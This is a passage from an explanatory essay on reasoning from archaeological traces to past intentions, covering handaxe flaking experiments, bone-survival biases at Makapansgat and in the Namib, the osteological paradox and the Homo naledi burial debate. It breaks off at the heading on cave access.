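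Random blows can produce a roughly symmetrical core because of how stone breaks. To remove a flake, a knapper needs an edge with a suitable angle and enough stone beneath it. Each flake leaves a hollow scar whose rim is often a good place to strike next. A blow there usually takes a flake off the neighbouring face, leaving scars on both sides of the edge between the two faces. As scars accumulate, a randomly chosen striking point is more likely to fall on one of these rims. On a flat starting flake, the usable edges run all the way round, so blows come from every side and the scars point towards the middle, which gives the core its rough symmetry.

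Fracture also makes the proportions of different stones more similar. The starting flakes were on average 2.6 times as wide as they were thick, and the cobbles 1.4 times. By the end, the averages were 1.9 and 1.8, which were not statistically different. Cores that became long and narrow tended to lose an end to a later blow, and the finished cores averaged about 1.3 times as long as they were wide, whether they began as flakes or cobbles. Fracture can also produce the Levallois-like flakes. Flaking around the rim can leave a dome of stone in the middle, and if a steep platform happens to form beside it, one blow can remove most of the dome.

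Moore and Perston call such results "spandrels", the word that evolutionary biologists use for features of organisms that arise as by-products.

The experimental pieces only partly resemble real handaxes. Their thickness was 55% of their width, very close to the average of 53% for handaxes from Olorgesailie. But their width was 71% of their length, compared with an average of 57% at Olorgesailie, so they were noticeably stubbier. Moore and Perston compare them to the crude early forms known as proto-bifaces and say the experiment produced nothing like the refined teardrops of the late Acheulean.

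The 5% is a share of 1,115 forms, which are stages in the flaking of 59 stones, but an excavator would find only the stage at which a knapper stopped. If knappers flaked like this and stopped at random moments, about one discarded core in twenty would pass for a handaxe. A site with 40 cores should then have about two. If it had 20 such cores, they would need another explanation. Moore and Perston similarly suggest that the abundance of a type may mean more than its first appearance.

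Although the platforms were chosen at random, the flaking was still purposeful. Moore used his skill to find the platforms, choose the hammer and aim the blow. He drew each flake's outline before striking it, and on average its sides were off from his line by no more than about 13% of the flake's width. He always tried for the largest possible flake. Moore and Perston acknowledge that early hominins often wanted something else, such as small removals to trim an edge. A less skilled knapper, or one who wanted small flakes, might have left different shapes. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when a skilled person plans one flake at a time, but we don't know how closely that describes anyone in the early Acheulean.

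Later work by Moore's group, the Stone Tools and Cognition Hub at the University of New England in Australia, supports this. Levallois-like results became significantly more common when the knapper could improve a platform before striking it, so a small change to what the knapper may do with a single flake can alter the whole collection. Perston also compared the random cores with those that *Homo floresiensis*, a small extinct human relative, left in Liang Bua cave in Indonesia, and found that random flaking could not account for some aspects of the cave's cores. This makes the method more credible because it shows that real tools can differ from the random ones.

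### Directing another person's hands

Ferar and colleagues also separated the skill of removing a flake from the skill of planning a series of them, but they were asking whether people could work out for themselves how to shape a handaxe. Many archaeologists hold that handaxes are so hard to shape that their makers must have copied the technique from other people. If that is right, the first handaxes mark the beginning of a kind of cultural learning that is rare or absent in other apes.

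The researchers used what they call the puppet method. A participant who had never knapped stone, or watched anyone do it, traced the outline of one flake at a time with a pen, and an expert knapper removed it if she thought she could. Only the participant had seen the target shape, and the expert could not remove flakes on her own initiative.

To check the method, four participants first tried to reproduce 12 invented shapes (six outlines in two sizes) from domes of glass, completing 45 attempts. Two people who had not seen the finished pieces then matched each one to the target shape it most resembled. One picked the shape the maker had intended for 27 pieces and the other for 26, compared with about four expected from guessing.

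The handaxe study had only two participants. Between them, they made five attempts in flint and basalt to copy a smooth plastic model with the average proportions of 2,925 real handaxes. Three specialists in stone tools, who knew nothing about the experiment, then classified the results. All three accepted one of the flint pieces as a handaxe, and one specialist accepted a second piece. Neither was a good copy of the model. The specialists gave the first an average of 2.7 out of 9 for its match, and the second got a 1. Handaxes that expert knappers had made from the same model averaged 7.5.

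Ferar and colleagues conclude that a handaxe's shape does not, on its own, prove that its maker copied the technique. The tiny sample matters less here because one success would be enough to refute the claim that nobody can manage it without a demonstration. A bigger worry is that the expert in this study knew the target was some kind of handaxe. She had made handaxes before and could have influenced the shape without realising it. The participants were also modern adults who had learned many other crafts and skills from people.

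None of this shows whether early hominins intended the shape, because the experimenters told the participants to copy it. But the experiment does let us compare specialists' labels with what the makers were known to intend. Both participants were aiming for a handaxe every time, yet some of the specialists labelled two of the pieces as Levallois cores, or something close to them. One specialist also classed two other pieces as cleavers, a separate type with a straight cutting edge at the end. Anyone who inferred the makers' intentions from those labels would have been wrong.

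### Big stones with sharp edges at Gona

Only ancient collections can show whether what experiments found possible actually happened. In *Imposed form in the Early Acheulean?* (2025), Stout, Liu and colleagues examined every flaked piece from four early Acheulean sites at Gona in Ethiopia, between about 1.7 and 1.2 million years old. They compared these with pieces from two sites in the same area that are more than 2.5 million years old and belong to the Oldowan, the simpler tradition that preceded the Acheulean. They looked at how the shape of the pieces varied with how intensively the maker had flaked them and how much of the surface the flaking covered. If makers were working towards a standard form, the most heavily worked pieces should come closest to it.

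Stout and colleagues found little evidence of separate tool types or of a standard that makers imposed on the stone. They did find that makers consistently chose certain raw materials and flaked the surfaces in ways that produced and maintained useful cutting edges on large cobbles and flakes. They propose that hominins at this time needed bigger tools, which would last longer and be better suited to transport and heavy cutting. The distinctive shapes may have resulted from making a large stone sharp and comfortable to hold.

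On this account, the makers designed the tools, in that they chose materials and methods to suit a purpose, but they weren't trying to make a teardrop shape. The account also reintroduces function as an explanation for the shape, the first of the causes Wynn thought he could exclude. Stout and colleagues caution that other sites may be different.

Méndez-Quintas, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Random walks in handaxe knapping before 1.2 million years ago*, found a lot of variation among 64 handaxes from another part of Ethiopia. The handaxes came from three collections at two sites in Melka Kunture, only 3.5 kilometres apart. Those in two of the collections had about 40 flake scars each, while those in the third had 16. Symmetry and choice of stone also differed. This variation doesn't fit well with one rigid template that everybody in the area followed. Yet most of the pieces have flaking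 around all or nearly all of the edge, and in two of the collections more than 80% also have fine trimming along the margin. Moore's rule of always taking the largest flake excluded such trimming, so we can't learn from his experiment what it was for.

### What defenders of imposed form can reply

Those who believe makers imposed the shape have good replies, especially for later periods. Late Acheulean handaxes can be thin, regular and highly symmetrical. Making one requires a series of intermediate goals, which Moore's procedure ruled out from the start. Ferar and colleagues accept that modern learners find late handaxes very difficult to make, even with someone to copy. At Boxgrove in England, hominins used a piece of elephant bone for precision knapping, which they would have had little reason to do if any sharp edge was enough. Nearly all of the case against imposed form concerns the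 first several hundred thousand years, so someone could accept it and still think the makers at Boxgrove knew exactly what shape they wanted.

Fracture alone also does not easily explain the regional differences that Clark and colleagues found. Random flaking brought very different stones to nearly the same proportions, so if only fracture determined shape, handaxes should look much the same everywhere. Differences in raw material do not seem to explain the variation either. Clark and colleagues cite an experiment in which a knapper copied one handaxe form in flint, basalt and obsidian, with no significant differences in the result. They think that hominins used handaxes differently from site to site, mainly keeping the edge sharp at some and preserving the tip at others, and do not conclude that each region had its own ideal shape. A toolmaker who preserves a tip does care about form, but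 perhaps only the form of the working end.

Another test is to compare stone tools with bone ones. Hominins made cleavers and scrapers from both materials, as Zimmer (2025) reported in The New York Times, and bone breaks differently from stone. If the same outline appeared in both, the geometry of stone fracture could not explain it, although a shared need for a big cutting edge still might.

The long survival of handaxes is harder to interpret because it fits so many explanations. Corbey, Jagich and colleagues (2016), in *The acheulean handaxe*, argued that the form was at least partly under genetic control, and compared it to a bird's song. The archaeologist John McNabb replied that handaxes unmistakably had a social origin, and that parsimony favours this view because it doesn't have to assume a genetic predisposition. Moore and Perston also appeal to parsimony, quoting Wynn and Frederick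 Coolidge's rule that if simpler actions or a simpler mind could have produced the traces, archaeologists must favour that explanation. Parsimony can't settle the matter until the two sides agree on whether to minimise assumptions about genes or about the makers' minds.

### Starting from the smallest sufficient intention

Likelihood ratios make the disagreement easier to handle. Random flaking produced an edge flaked on both faces on all 59 stones, and a knapper with a handaxe in mind would produce one every time too. The ratio is 1, so this edge, which archaeologists have often read as a sign of design, is no evidence of a plan for the shape. The proportions of a handaxe are better evidence. Random flaking produced them at 5% of its stages. If a knapper who wanted them would get them 80% of the time (an invented figure), finding them on a core taken at random would favour the plan by 16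 to 1. If an archaeologist had picked that core out of a large pile because it looked like a handaxe, the ratio would be much lower, as it was for the eoliths.

A ratio of 1 doesn't support the simpler mind either, so Wynn and Coolidge's rule is advice about what odds to start with. That advice is sensible for early hominins, since modern knappers plan many steps ahead and easily assume that others did too. It would be poor advice for a workshop where we know everyone worked from drawings.

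A toolmaker who intends only to make a sharp edge can produce a regular shape without wanting it. Anyone who claims that the shape was the goal therefore needs a null model of a toolmaker with the simplest intentions sufficient for the work. Moore and Perston built such a model for a knapper who wants only the next big flake. For Gona, the model would need a knapper who wants a large tool with a lasting edge, and researchers would need to find out how often that aim alone produces a handaxe.

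## How does loss of evidence distort the inference?

Flint hardly decays, so the disputes over eoliths and handaxes were about what had shaped the stones and rarely about which stones had disappeared. Bones are often lost, some kinds much faster than others. In the 1950s the anatomist Raymond Dart mistook the results of this uneven loss for choices made by early hominins.

### Dart's clubs and saws

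Dart named the early hominin *Australopithecus africanus* in 1925. Twenty years later he turned to the Makapansgat Limeworks, a South African cave where lime miners had blasted out blocks of fossil-rich rock. His team chipped 7,159 pieces of bone from the blocks and identified 4,560 of them. More than 90% of these came from at least 293 antelopes, according to a chapter by the palaeontologist C. K. Brain in *Breathing Life into Fossils* (Pickering, Schick and Toth, 2007).

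Antelope jaws were plentiful, chest vertebrae were scarce, and there were no tail bones. The oddest case was the humerus, the upper bone of the front leg. *Carnivore Damage to Antelope Bones and Its Archaeological Implications* (Richardson, 1980) lists Dart's counts as 336 elbow ends and only 33 shoulder ends.

Every humerus has an elbow end and a shoulder end, so chance can't explain a gap that size between their counts. Dart concluded that hominins had carried useful parts to the cave and left the rest where they killed the animals. The elbow end of a humerus makes a good club, and a toothed jaw can serve as a saw. The baboon and carnivore remains were nearly all skulls, which he attributed to head-hunting. From these bone counts, Dart inferred an "osteodontokeratic" (bone, tooth and horn) culture and described our ancestors as "confirmed killers".

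He was right that something had been selecting the bones. His mistake was to assume that it needed a purpose.

### Goats in the Namib

In 1965 Brain noticed goat bones on the sand around the villages of Khoekhoe herders in the Namib Desert, and he eventually collected 2,373 pieces. The villagers ate nearly everything on a goat and did not choose bones to make tools. They smashed the marrow bones between two stones, chewed the softer parts and threw the remains to their dogs, which gnawed them for days.

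The jaws came from at least 64 goats, which would have had 128 humeri. Brain found about 82 of the elbow ends (64%) and none of the shoulder ends.

| Part | Makapansgat antelopes (at least 293) | Namib goats (at least 64) |
|---|---|---|
| Humerus, elbow end | 336 (57%) | about 82 (64%) |
| Humerus, shoulder end | 33 (6%) | 0 |
| Tail vertebrae | 0 | 0 |

When Brain ranked all the parts by how well they had survived, the two collections looked remarkably similar.

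The explanation is mostly mechanical. The elbow end of a goat's humerus is narrow, compact and about as dense as water, while the shoulder end is wide, thin-walled and spongy, and only about 60% as dense. The two ends also fuse to the shaft at different ages, the elbow end by about 12 months and the shoulder end at about 36. Until an end fuses, cartilage joins it to the shaft and it breaks off easily. The herders killed many of their goats at just under a year old, when the elbow end was already too hard to chew and the shoulder end was still soft.

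Brain's findings also cast doubt on Dart's evidence that hominins had used the bones. Brain picked up many pointed pieces with a polish, as if from long handling, but the villagers told him they did not use bone tools. He found most of these pieces along paths and around a water hole where 460 goats drank every day. The sun had turned the surface of the bones chalky, and sand stirred by hooves and feet had rubbed it smooth.

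Brain took the goat bones to Dart's laboratory and explained them. Dart thought it over in silence, then called the result "wonderful" because it brought them nearer the truth. Within days he nominated Brain for an award. In *The contribution of Raymond Dart to the development of cave taphonomy* (1997), Brain credited Dart with asking the questions that specialists in cave bones still ask, including how the bones got in, which parts are present and what damage they suffered.

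### Who brought the bones in?

The goat bones showed that a lopsided collection doesn't require a toolmaker. They left open whether hominins had a part in Makapansgat, because people had handled all the goats. When Brain watched villagers eat a goat with the dogs kept away, the villagers themselves chewed off the shoulder ends of the humeri.

Richardson used this point to defend part of Dart's theory. He recorded what carnivores did to 89 carcasses, from young springbok to giraffes. When spotted hyenas fed on large animals, denser bone ends escaped damage better (a correlation of 0.80). With smaller animals, they crushed nearly everything, and the ends that survived did so by chance. Hyenas should therefore leave a bigger survival gap between dense and less dense ends in large animals. At Makapansgat the gap was bigger in small ones, with 291 elbow ends to 7 shoulder ends among animals under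 about 100 kilograms, against 45 to 26 among heavier ones. Richardson thought this fitted hominins who snapped the smaller bones in half for marrow, and concluded that australopithecines were the main collectors.

His observations of carnivores were better founded than his account of hominins. He relied mainly on argument to work out what hominins would leave, with support from the goats and three collections from ancient sites in Germany. He disregarded the dogs because he thought they were too small to alter the pattern. The carcasses he studied also lay in the open, whereas the disputed bones came from a cave.

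Dart dismissed the bone-collecting hyena as a myth, but field studies later found that spotted, brown and striped hyenas all carry large numbers of bones to their dens. Brain reported that by 2007 the prevailing view was that striped hyenas had filled the low parts of the cave, and that porcupines had contributed some of the bones, as had other carnivores such as leopards.

Carnivores could also account for the skulls. In 1957 the American anthropologist Sherwood Washburn described kills in the Wankie Game Reserve, in what is now Zimbabwe, where carnivores often left the head and jaws. Brain later gave three captive cheetahs a baboon weighing 29.5 kilograms, and by the next day they had eaten its entire backbone. When he gave them a sheep of almost the same weight, they left the backbone intact except for the tail. A predator that ate both kinds of animal would leave many parts of an antelope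 but little more than the skull of a primate. Bone density does not fully explain the difference. The size and shape of the bones and the taste of the flesh around them may also matter.

Washburn had asked in his title whether australopithecines were the hunters or the hunted. Brain used the same question as the title of his 1981 book on the South African caves, and concluded that carnivores had brought many of the hominins in. His most famous evidence was SK 54, a 1.8- to 1.9-million-year-old piece of a young hominin's skull from Swartkrans cave. It has two punctures whose size and spacing match the canine teeth of a fossil leopard from the same deposit.

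Brain assigned the skull to *Paranthropus robustus*, a heavy-jawed relative of our own genus, *Homo*. It became a standard example of the idea that *Paranthropus* was prey while early *Homo*, with better tools and cleverer behaviour, was becoming a predator. In 2024 palaeoanthropologists who had re-examined the skull argued that it probably belonged to *Homo erectus*. The lines where the chewing muscles attached are far apart, for example, whereas in *Paranthropus* they come close together or meet in a crest. The new label is tentative because the skull is crushed and its owner was not fully grown. It doesn't affect the evidence that a leopard bit the skull, but it removes the best-known support for a contrast between the two hominins. Relabelling one skull makes a serious difference because so few bitten skulls have survived.

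### Putting survival into the calculation

Suppose 100 bones of one type and 100 of another enter a cave, and 80% of the first type survive, but only 10% of the second. An excavator who finds every surviving bone will have 80 of the first type and 10 of the second. Anyone who ignores this difference in survival will think somebody preferred the first type.

The missing terms belong in the middle of the chain from intention to find:

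expected number found = number brought in × chance of surviving × chance of discovery

Every hypothesis, including the one about choice, has to account for differences in survival. If somebody had brought in eight of the first bone for every one of the second, the first bone's better survival would have multiplied that ratio by eight, and the excavator should find about 64 to 1. The observed ratio of 8 to 1 is therefore evidence against such a preference. Losing both bones at the same rate would have distorted the inference much less. If half of each had vanished at random, the excavator would have had a smaller collection but about the right ratio.

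Dividing each number found by its survival rate corrects the count, so 80 ÷ 0.8 and 10 ÷ 0.1 both give 100. The rates must come from somewhere other than the collection itself, because ten finds could mean that 100 bones arrived and 10% survived, or that 10 arrived and all survived. The correction is also more sensitive to errors in the rate when few bones survive. If the true rate for the second bone were 5%, the 10 finds would represent 200 bones, and if it were 20%, they would represent 50. When nothing survives, no correction is possible, so the goats' missing shoulder ends are consistent with any number of goats.

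Brain could work out survival rates in the Namib because he knew that whole goats had entered the villages. Naomi Cleghorn and Curtis Marean stress this advantage in another chapter of the volume by Pickering and colleagues. At Makapansgat, researchers also have to work out whether whole antelopes arrived. Comparing the two ends of the same bone helps a little. They usually arrive together, so if one end is found less often than the other, the cause is more likely to be destruction than transport.

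Even Brain's percentages depend on what had survived. He based them on the 64 goats he could count from jaws, but the horns came from about 190. Horn lasts for years in the desert, and in long-abandoned villages it was all that remained. If Brain had used the horns as his baseline, the survival rate for elbow ends would have dropped from 64% to about 22%, but the ratio of elbow ends to shoulder ends would have stayed the same.

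Archaeologists can also lose evidence themselves. When they don't count the shaft fragments of long bones, a collection looks like mostly heads and feet. Carnivores make this worse, because they eat the greasy ends of long bones, which are the easiest parts to identify, and leave splinters of the shaft. Cleghorn and Marean call the head-and-foot pattern the most widespread in archaeological collections of animal bone. At some Italian caves, it led to the view that Neanderthals had scavenged heads and carried them home. Cleghorn and Marean point out that in all such collections, someone left out the shaft fragments. This loss is unusually easy to repair if a museum kept the fragments, because they can still be counted.

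### Losses by people and losses by nature

In the 1970s the archaeologist Michael Schiffer divided the processes that change the archaeological record into two groups. Cultural transformations are things that people do, such as reusing, sweeping up, dumping and digging. Natural (or "non-cultural") transformations include decay, erosion and burrowing by animals. Some losses involve both. Gnawing is natural behavior for dogs, for example, but the Namib dogs were gnawing bones that people had thrown.

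Schiffer also distinguished rubbish that people leave where they used it from rubbish that they dump elsewhere. *One man's trash is another man's treasure* (Brönnimann, Wimmer and colleagues, 2020) shows how much this matters at Basel-Gasfabrik, a Swiss settlement from the last two centuries BC. Excavators have recovered more than 700,000 artefacts and 1.6 million animal bones there, yet they cannot list the contents of a single house. Even with a microscope, researchers found no household debris directly above the floors, presumably because people kept the floors clean or covered them. Most of the finds come from nearly 600 large pits, many of which probably began as grain stores or cellars. People later filled them with refuse, so the objects in a pit don't reveal what it was originally for.

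Damage to the finds can help reconstruct some of these movements. Bones and potsherds from the open layers at Basel had weathered badly, while those in one large pit were uniformly well preserved, which suggests that people filled it quickly. Brönnimann and colleagues think the villagers kept some of their waste in heaps as a store of materials, in which case the way they cleared up is itself evidence of what they wanted.

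Schiffer's division also affects the calculation. Rain destroys a bone regardless of why someone brought it home, so the survival rate is usually the same under each hypothesis about intent. But people may clean up because of what they were doing. A thief sweeps up crumbs that an innocent snacker would leave. The survival rate then differs between the two hypotheses, and an investigator who uses a single rate for both will get the wrong answer even if that rate is correct on average.

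Researchers still have to measure the rates. In *Bones: Ancient Men and Modern Myths* (1981), the archaeologist Lewis Binford demanded that researchers test the links between traces and causes in the present, where they can observe both, before using them to explain the past. He called these tested links middle-range theory. The tests must be independent of the claim they support. For example, researchers can't use the bones at Makapansgat to learn what hominins do to bones, then use that knowledge to show that hominins collected the bones there.

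Cleghorn and Marean draw several requirements from Binford's and Brain's work. Researchers should identify every process that could produce the trace, study each one today, and look for signs that tell them apart. They also have to show that the process would have worked the same way in the past. The archaeologist Diane Gifford-Gonzalez broke the link between a process and its trace into parts that can be checked separately. If a hyena bites a bone, for example, the hyena is the actor, its tooth is the effector, the skid of the tooth across the bone is the immediate cause, and the groove is the trace. An experiment may establish that skidding teeth make such grooves without identifying which animal made a particular groove.

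Some researchers object that not everything that happened in the past can be observed today. Nobody can watch a sabre-toothed cat eat, and no experiment lasts a million years, so they compare ancient collections with one another instead. Cleghorn and Marean reply that such comparisons are a good source of hypotheses but cannot confirm them, because nobody saw the cause in any of the cases. This seems right, although it means that researchers must use stand-ins to study extinct predators. Brain fed his cheetahs partly because he hoped to learn something from them about sabre-tooths.

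A sound link between a trace and its cause can also mislead when the trace is older than the deposit. Brain found wind-blown sand in the older sediments at Makapansgat and Sterkfontein and inferred that the climate had been dry when those sediments formed. The geologist Karl Butzer later pointed out that much of the region was still covered in sand from a far earlier desert. Wind had laid down the grains, but long before they washed into the caves.

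### When more damage means better health

Loss of evidence can reverse the direction of a difference as well as change its size. In 1992 the anthropologist James Wood and colleagues described a problem they called the osteological paradox. Lesions, the marks of illness on a skeleton, take time to form. A person who dies quickly may leave a skeleton with no lesions, while one who survives may carry them for life.

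Suppose the same disease strikes 100 children in each of two villages. In the poor village, 80 die before their bones change and 20 recover with healed lesions. In the well-fed village, 20 die and 80 recover. An archaeologist who later digs up all 200 skeletons finds lesions on 20% of those from the poor village and 80% of those from the well-fed one. If the archaeologist treats lesions as a sign of poor health, they will wrongly conclude that the well-fed village was less healthy.

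Researchers can remedy this by recording more than whether a lesion is present. Age at death is a strong clue, since 80 of the skeletons in the poor village would belong to children, though a village with a high birth rate also buries more children. Healing is another clue. *From Optimism to Opportunity* (McFadden, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a review of the paradox, describes a study of medieval London in which people with healed lesions on the surface of their bones tended to live longer than their peers, while those with active lesions died younger.

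Marks of past stress on bones and teeth can go with frailty in one population and resilience in another. Among Ancestral Puebloans in North America, people with growth defects in their tooth enamel had a higher risk of death. Among children in medieval Ireland, those with more skeletal signs of stress had survived longer. Researchers therefore need to work out which is true of the population they are studying.

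McFadden and colleagues complain that many researchers mention the paradox and then carry on as before, or bring it up only when a result surprises them. Correcting only the surprising results makes a set of studies agree with what the researchers expected. The review recommends agent-based models, which simulate many individuals who fall ill, recover and die according to set rules. By varying hidden factors such as frailty, researchers can see how many different histories would leave the same skeletons in a cemetery. But the models can compare only the explanations that researchers have thought to include.

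### When a missing trace counts

Brain's 2,373 goat remains included no tail bones. In the meal he observed, people chewed and swallowed all 15 of the animal's tail vertebrae. At 15 per animal, the 64 goats in his collection would have had 960. Knife marks are also missing from about 85% of the goat bones researchers later re-examined, even though people had butchered all the animals.

The absence of a trace is good evidence that an event didn't happen only if the event would probably have left the trace, the trace would probably have lasted, and someone would probably have found it. Suppose each step has a 90% chance of success. If the event happened, the trace would be found 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and missing 27% of the time. If the event didn't happen, the trace would always be missing. A missing trace is therefore nearly four times as likely if there was no event, which is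 moderately good evidence. If the chance of lasting falls to 10%, the trace would be missing 92% of the time even if the event happened, and the likelihood ratio drops to about 1.1. A thorough search can't make up for that. An investigator who finds a gap in a computer log has to consider the same three steps.

A missing trace is more informative when something equally fragile has survived. The lack of crocodile ridge marks at FLK Zinj is some evidence that none were made, because other marks are still visible on the same bones. The absence of small fish bones is informative in a layer that has preserved mouse bones, but means almost nothing where only horn and teeth are left.

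Even when something was truly absent from a site, its absence may be evidence about a different question from the one being asked. At Klasies River in South Africa, the archaeologist Richard Klein noted that the animal remains from the Middle Stone Age lacked fish and flying birds but included docile prey such as eland. He inferred that people then were less capable hunters than those of the Later Stone Age. Archaeologists now widely accept that Middle Stone Age people successfully hunted large and dangerous animals (Ezeimo 2024). The missing fish bones might show that nobody at the site fished, but skilled buffalo hunters could have had no interest in fish.

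## Can traces show why something was done?

Explaining why nobody seems to have fished at Klasies River partly means working out what people wanted. In 1954 the British archaeologist Christopher Hawkes ranked questions about the past by how hard they are to answer from objects alone. Techniques are the easiest to infer, because a pot or an axe often shows how somebody made it, followed by how people fed themselves. Social and political institutions are considerably harder, and religious belief is the hardest. Archaeologists call this ranking Hawkes's ladder, and forensic scientists rank their own claims in a similar way.

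In *From Things to Thinking*, Currie and Killin explain why practical activity is thought to be easier to infer from traces than myths or politics. The environment and the need to survive tightly limit what people can do, so a hearth or a fish trap has few possible explanations, while myths and politics could have taken many more forms.

### Three responses to the ladder

In the 1960s and 1970s, processual archaeologists wanted inferences about the past that they could test as strictly as other scientists test theirs. Lewis Binford, one of their leaders, thought archaeologists could in principle infer past social life and ideas, because these depend so closely on how people make a living. In practice, many of his colleagues kept to studying subsistence and settlement, where the inferences seemed safer.

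Interpretive archaeologists reply that nobody can leave meaning out, even on the lower rungs. Suppose a village's rubbish contains no pig bones. An archaeologist studying diet might conclude that pigs were scarce, but a religious ban on pork would leave the same rubbish. Ian Hodder, the best known of the interpretive archaeologists, drew on the philosopher R. G. Collingwood, who also excavated Roman sites in Britain. Collingwood held that historians understand an action only when they recover the thought behind it.

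Collingwood's work on Hadrian's Wall shows how an idea about purpose can lead to a test. In 1921 he proposed that the wall was a raised walkway for sentries, although many people assumed that Roman soldiers had fought from the top of it. Raiders could have got round the wall by boat at the western end, so he expected to find watchtowers further down the coast. Old reports described such towers, which scholars had largely forgotten, and later fieldwork found more. The towers are good evidence that the Romans wanted to watch the coast, but weaker evidence about how they used the top of the wall, because an army that fought from it would have wanted to watch the coast too. Archaeologists still argue about whether the wall had a walkway at all.

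In *The deconstruction of intentionality in archaeology*, Davis (1992) pointed out that old and new schools both start from surviving things and work back to the people who made them, looking for the meanings those things held. Davis thought both schools relied on unexamined assumptions in doing this.

Cognitive archaeologists often try to infer only the minimum mental abilities needed to produce a trace, which Currie and Killin call a minimal-capacity inference. Around the time of the Hohle Fels bone flute, people also made flutes from mammoth ivory. They had to saw a piece to length, split it lengthwise, hollow out both halves and glue them back together with an airtight seal. Whatever the flute was for, its maker must have been able to carry out a long series of steps in order. Such an inference holds only if the trace could not have been made without the inferred abilities, as the disputes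 over handaxes showed.

Currie and Killin distinguish this from a causal-association inference, which relies on what usually occurs together. Replicas suggest that ivory flutes sounded no better than bone ones and needed resealing after about half an hour of playing. Some researchers think ivory flutes were a mark of status, since objects that are hard to make but have little practical advantage tend to occur alongside differences in rank. This inference gets further up the ladder, but it is less secure because people have other reasons to make difficult things.

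Knowing what people were capable of still doesn't reveal what they wanted. In *Intentions, goals, and the archaeological record* (2002), the philosopher Welshon argues that the same bodily movements are compatible with more than one intention. Someone who digs a hole, puts a body in it and fills it in may be grieving, keeping scavengers away, getting rid of a smell or hiding a killing, and the hole would look much the same in each case. Welshon adds that this complicates claims about mental ability, because we can't work out what abilities an intention requires if we don't know which intention someone had. The problem affects an inference from burial to a belief in an afterlife, but not the inference from the ivory flute, which starts from the steps of the work.

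### What a burial should leave in the ground

The dispute over *Homo naledi* concerns both whether anyone dug graves and what the graves would mean. This extinct human relative had a brain about a third the size of ours. Since 2013, excavators have recovered some 1,500 of its fossils from the Rising Star cave system near Johannesburg. Many come from a group of chambers about 30 metres underground and are probably between 335,000 and 241,000 years old. If *H. naledi* buried its dead there, it did so up to 160,000 years before the earliest known burials in Africa by our species.

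In *Evidence for deliberate burial of the dead by Homo naledi*, Berger, Makhubela and colleagues (2025) define burial as hominins digging a hole, putting a body or parts of one into it, and covering the remains. The definition doesn't require grave goods or special body positions, because many human cultures bury people without either.

Each step of a burial should leave a trace. Digging cuts through layers of soil, so the layers should stop at the edge of the pit, and the soil people put back should be jumbled. If they covered the body soon after death, the bones of some small joints should still be in place. The joints of the hand, for example, come apart early in decay, and their bones drop out of place unless soil holds them.

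### The 2023 reviews

*Evidence for deliberate burial of the dead by Homo naledi* first appeared in 2023 in eLife, which publishes reviewers' reports alongside its papers. The reviewers were not convinced. One complained that the team had set out to support burial instead of testing it, comparing it only with a body decaying in an open natural hollow and ignoring soil slumping and erosion, which earlier work had reported in the cave. This reviewer wanted the team to start by assuming that soil had covered the bodies naturally.

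Another reviewer asked for an archaeothanatological analysis, which uses how bodies decay to work out how a skeleton originally lay. The team had said that many bones were still joined, but had not reported which joints were intact, in what order the joints would have come apart, or how far the loose bones had moved.

The third reviewer questioned whether intact joints were evidence of burial. Archaeologists usually take them as a sign of burial because scavengers or later visitors would otherwise have scattered the bones. But carnivores don't seem to have used these chambers, and nobody lived there. An intact bear skeleton deep in a European cave wouldn't persuade anyone that somebody had buried the bear. If a body would probably have stayed together whether or not it was buried, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The reviewer also objected that two of the supposed graves were still in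 the ground and that the team had removed the third in blocks without excavating it.

Two published critiques followed. María Martinón-Torres and colleagues argued in the Journal of Human Evolution that there was no scientific evidence for burial, and that *H. naledi* might have had an easier way into the chambers than the present one. Kimberly Foecke and colleagues, writing in PaleoAnthropology, re-examined the soil chemistry and found no support for the claim that the soil around the bones differed from the rest of the floor in a way that would reveal a pit.

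### The 2025 version

The final version is much longer and considers more rival explanations. It covers one concentration of bones in the Hill Antechamber, near the entrance to these chambers, and two in the Dinaledi Chamber beyond it. The largest is the Puzzle Box, where the bones of at least six individuals lay tangled together.

| Explanation | What it should leave | What Berger and colleagues report |
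|---|---|---|
| Burial | Layers that stop at a pit; intact small joints; jumbled soil | Interrupted layers; an intact hand and a nearly complete foot; unlayered soil |
| Slow natural covering | Bones that settled flat; finely layered soil | Bones standing nearly upright; lumps of mud up to 2 cm across among them |
| Slumping soil | A steep slope or a drain; neighbouring bones tilted the same way | Undisturbed soil under the Puzzle Box; upright bones touching flat ones |
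| Bodies dropped in at the entrance | A continuous heap that spreads from the entrance | Separate concentrations, two of them beyond passages less than 50 cm wide |

The reply to the bear argument is that even an undisturbed body collapses as it rots. A bare ribcage falls flat, but some ribs in the Dinaledi Chamber were still nearly vertical, so soil must have been holding them before the flesh had gone. This makes slow covering a poor explanation, but it is weaker evidence against a sudden slump, which could also bury a body before it rotted. The team relies mainly on the shape of the cave and the soil underneath to argue against a slump. A baboon tooth about 635,000 years old lay in that soil, below the Puzzle Box, which suggests the ground there had not moved since long before *H. naledi* arrived.

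Slumping is harder to dismiss in the Hill Antechamber, where the floor slopes at up to 30 degrees. Berger and colleagues answer that the bones lie near the top of the slope, where soil would tend to slide away, and that the foot is tilted against the slope. They worked out these positions from scans of the unexcavated blocks. Full excavation could test this better by exposing the edges of the pit.

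The chemistry helps less because it can't show that there was a pit. The team now reports that the soil around one skeleton resembles the soil nearby, apart from material that came from the bones. As the team says, this fits diggers putting the same soil back. It also counts against a hollow that slowly filled with soil from elsewhere. But floor soil that nobody had dug would match its surroundings too.

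The team also rejects the demand that researchers rule out natural explanations first. In 1989 the archaeologist Robert Gargett wrote of possible human deposits that "it must be shown that nature could not" have produced them. Berger and colleagues object that researchers apply this rule more strictly to Neanderthals than to recent people, and that a clever critic can always invent another chain of natural accidents.

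They have a point about the double standard. Researchers can reasonably start with lower odds of burial for a species with no other known graves, but the same cut through the same soil should shift those odds by the same factor whichever species the body belonged to. Researchers would still need a null model, an estimate of how often bodies in a quiet, damp cave end up half upright and partly joined when nobody buries them, and there are few experiments to base it on. The team cites one that followed bodies decaying uncovered in pits, but the third reviewer thought it mostly showed how many variables remain unknown.

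The history of the dispute is another reason for caution about ruling out rival explanations one by one. In 2015, many of the same researchers considered several explanations for the bones but did not consider whether *H. naledi* had dug into the floor. The 2023 version left out slumping. Both times, they chose the best explanation from an incomplete list, and Berger and colleagues accept that someone may yet think of another explanation.

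### How hard was the cave to reach?

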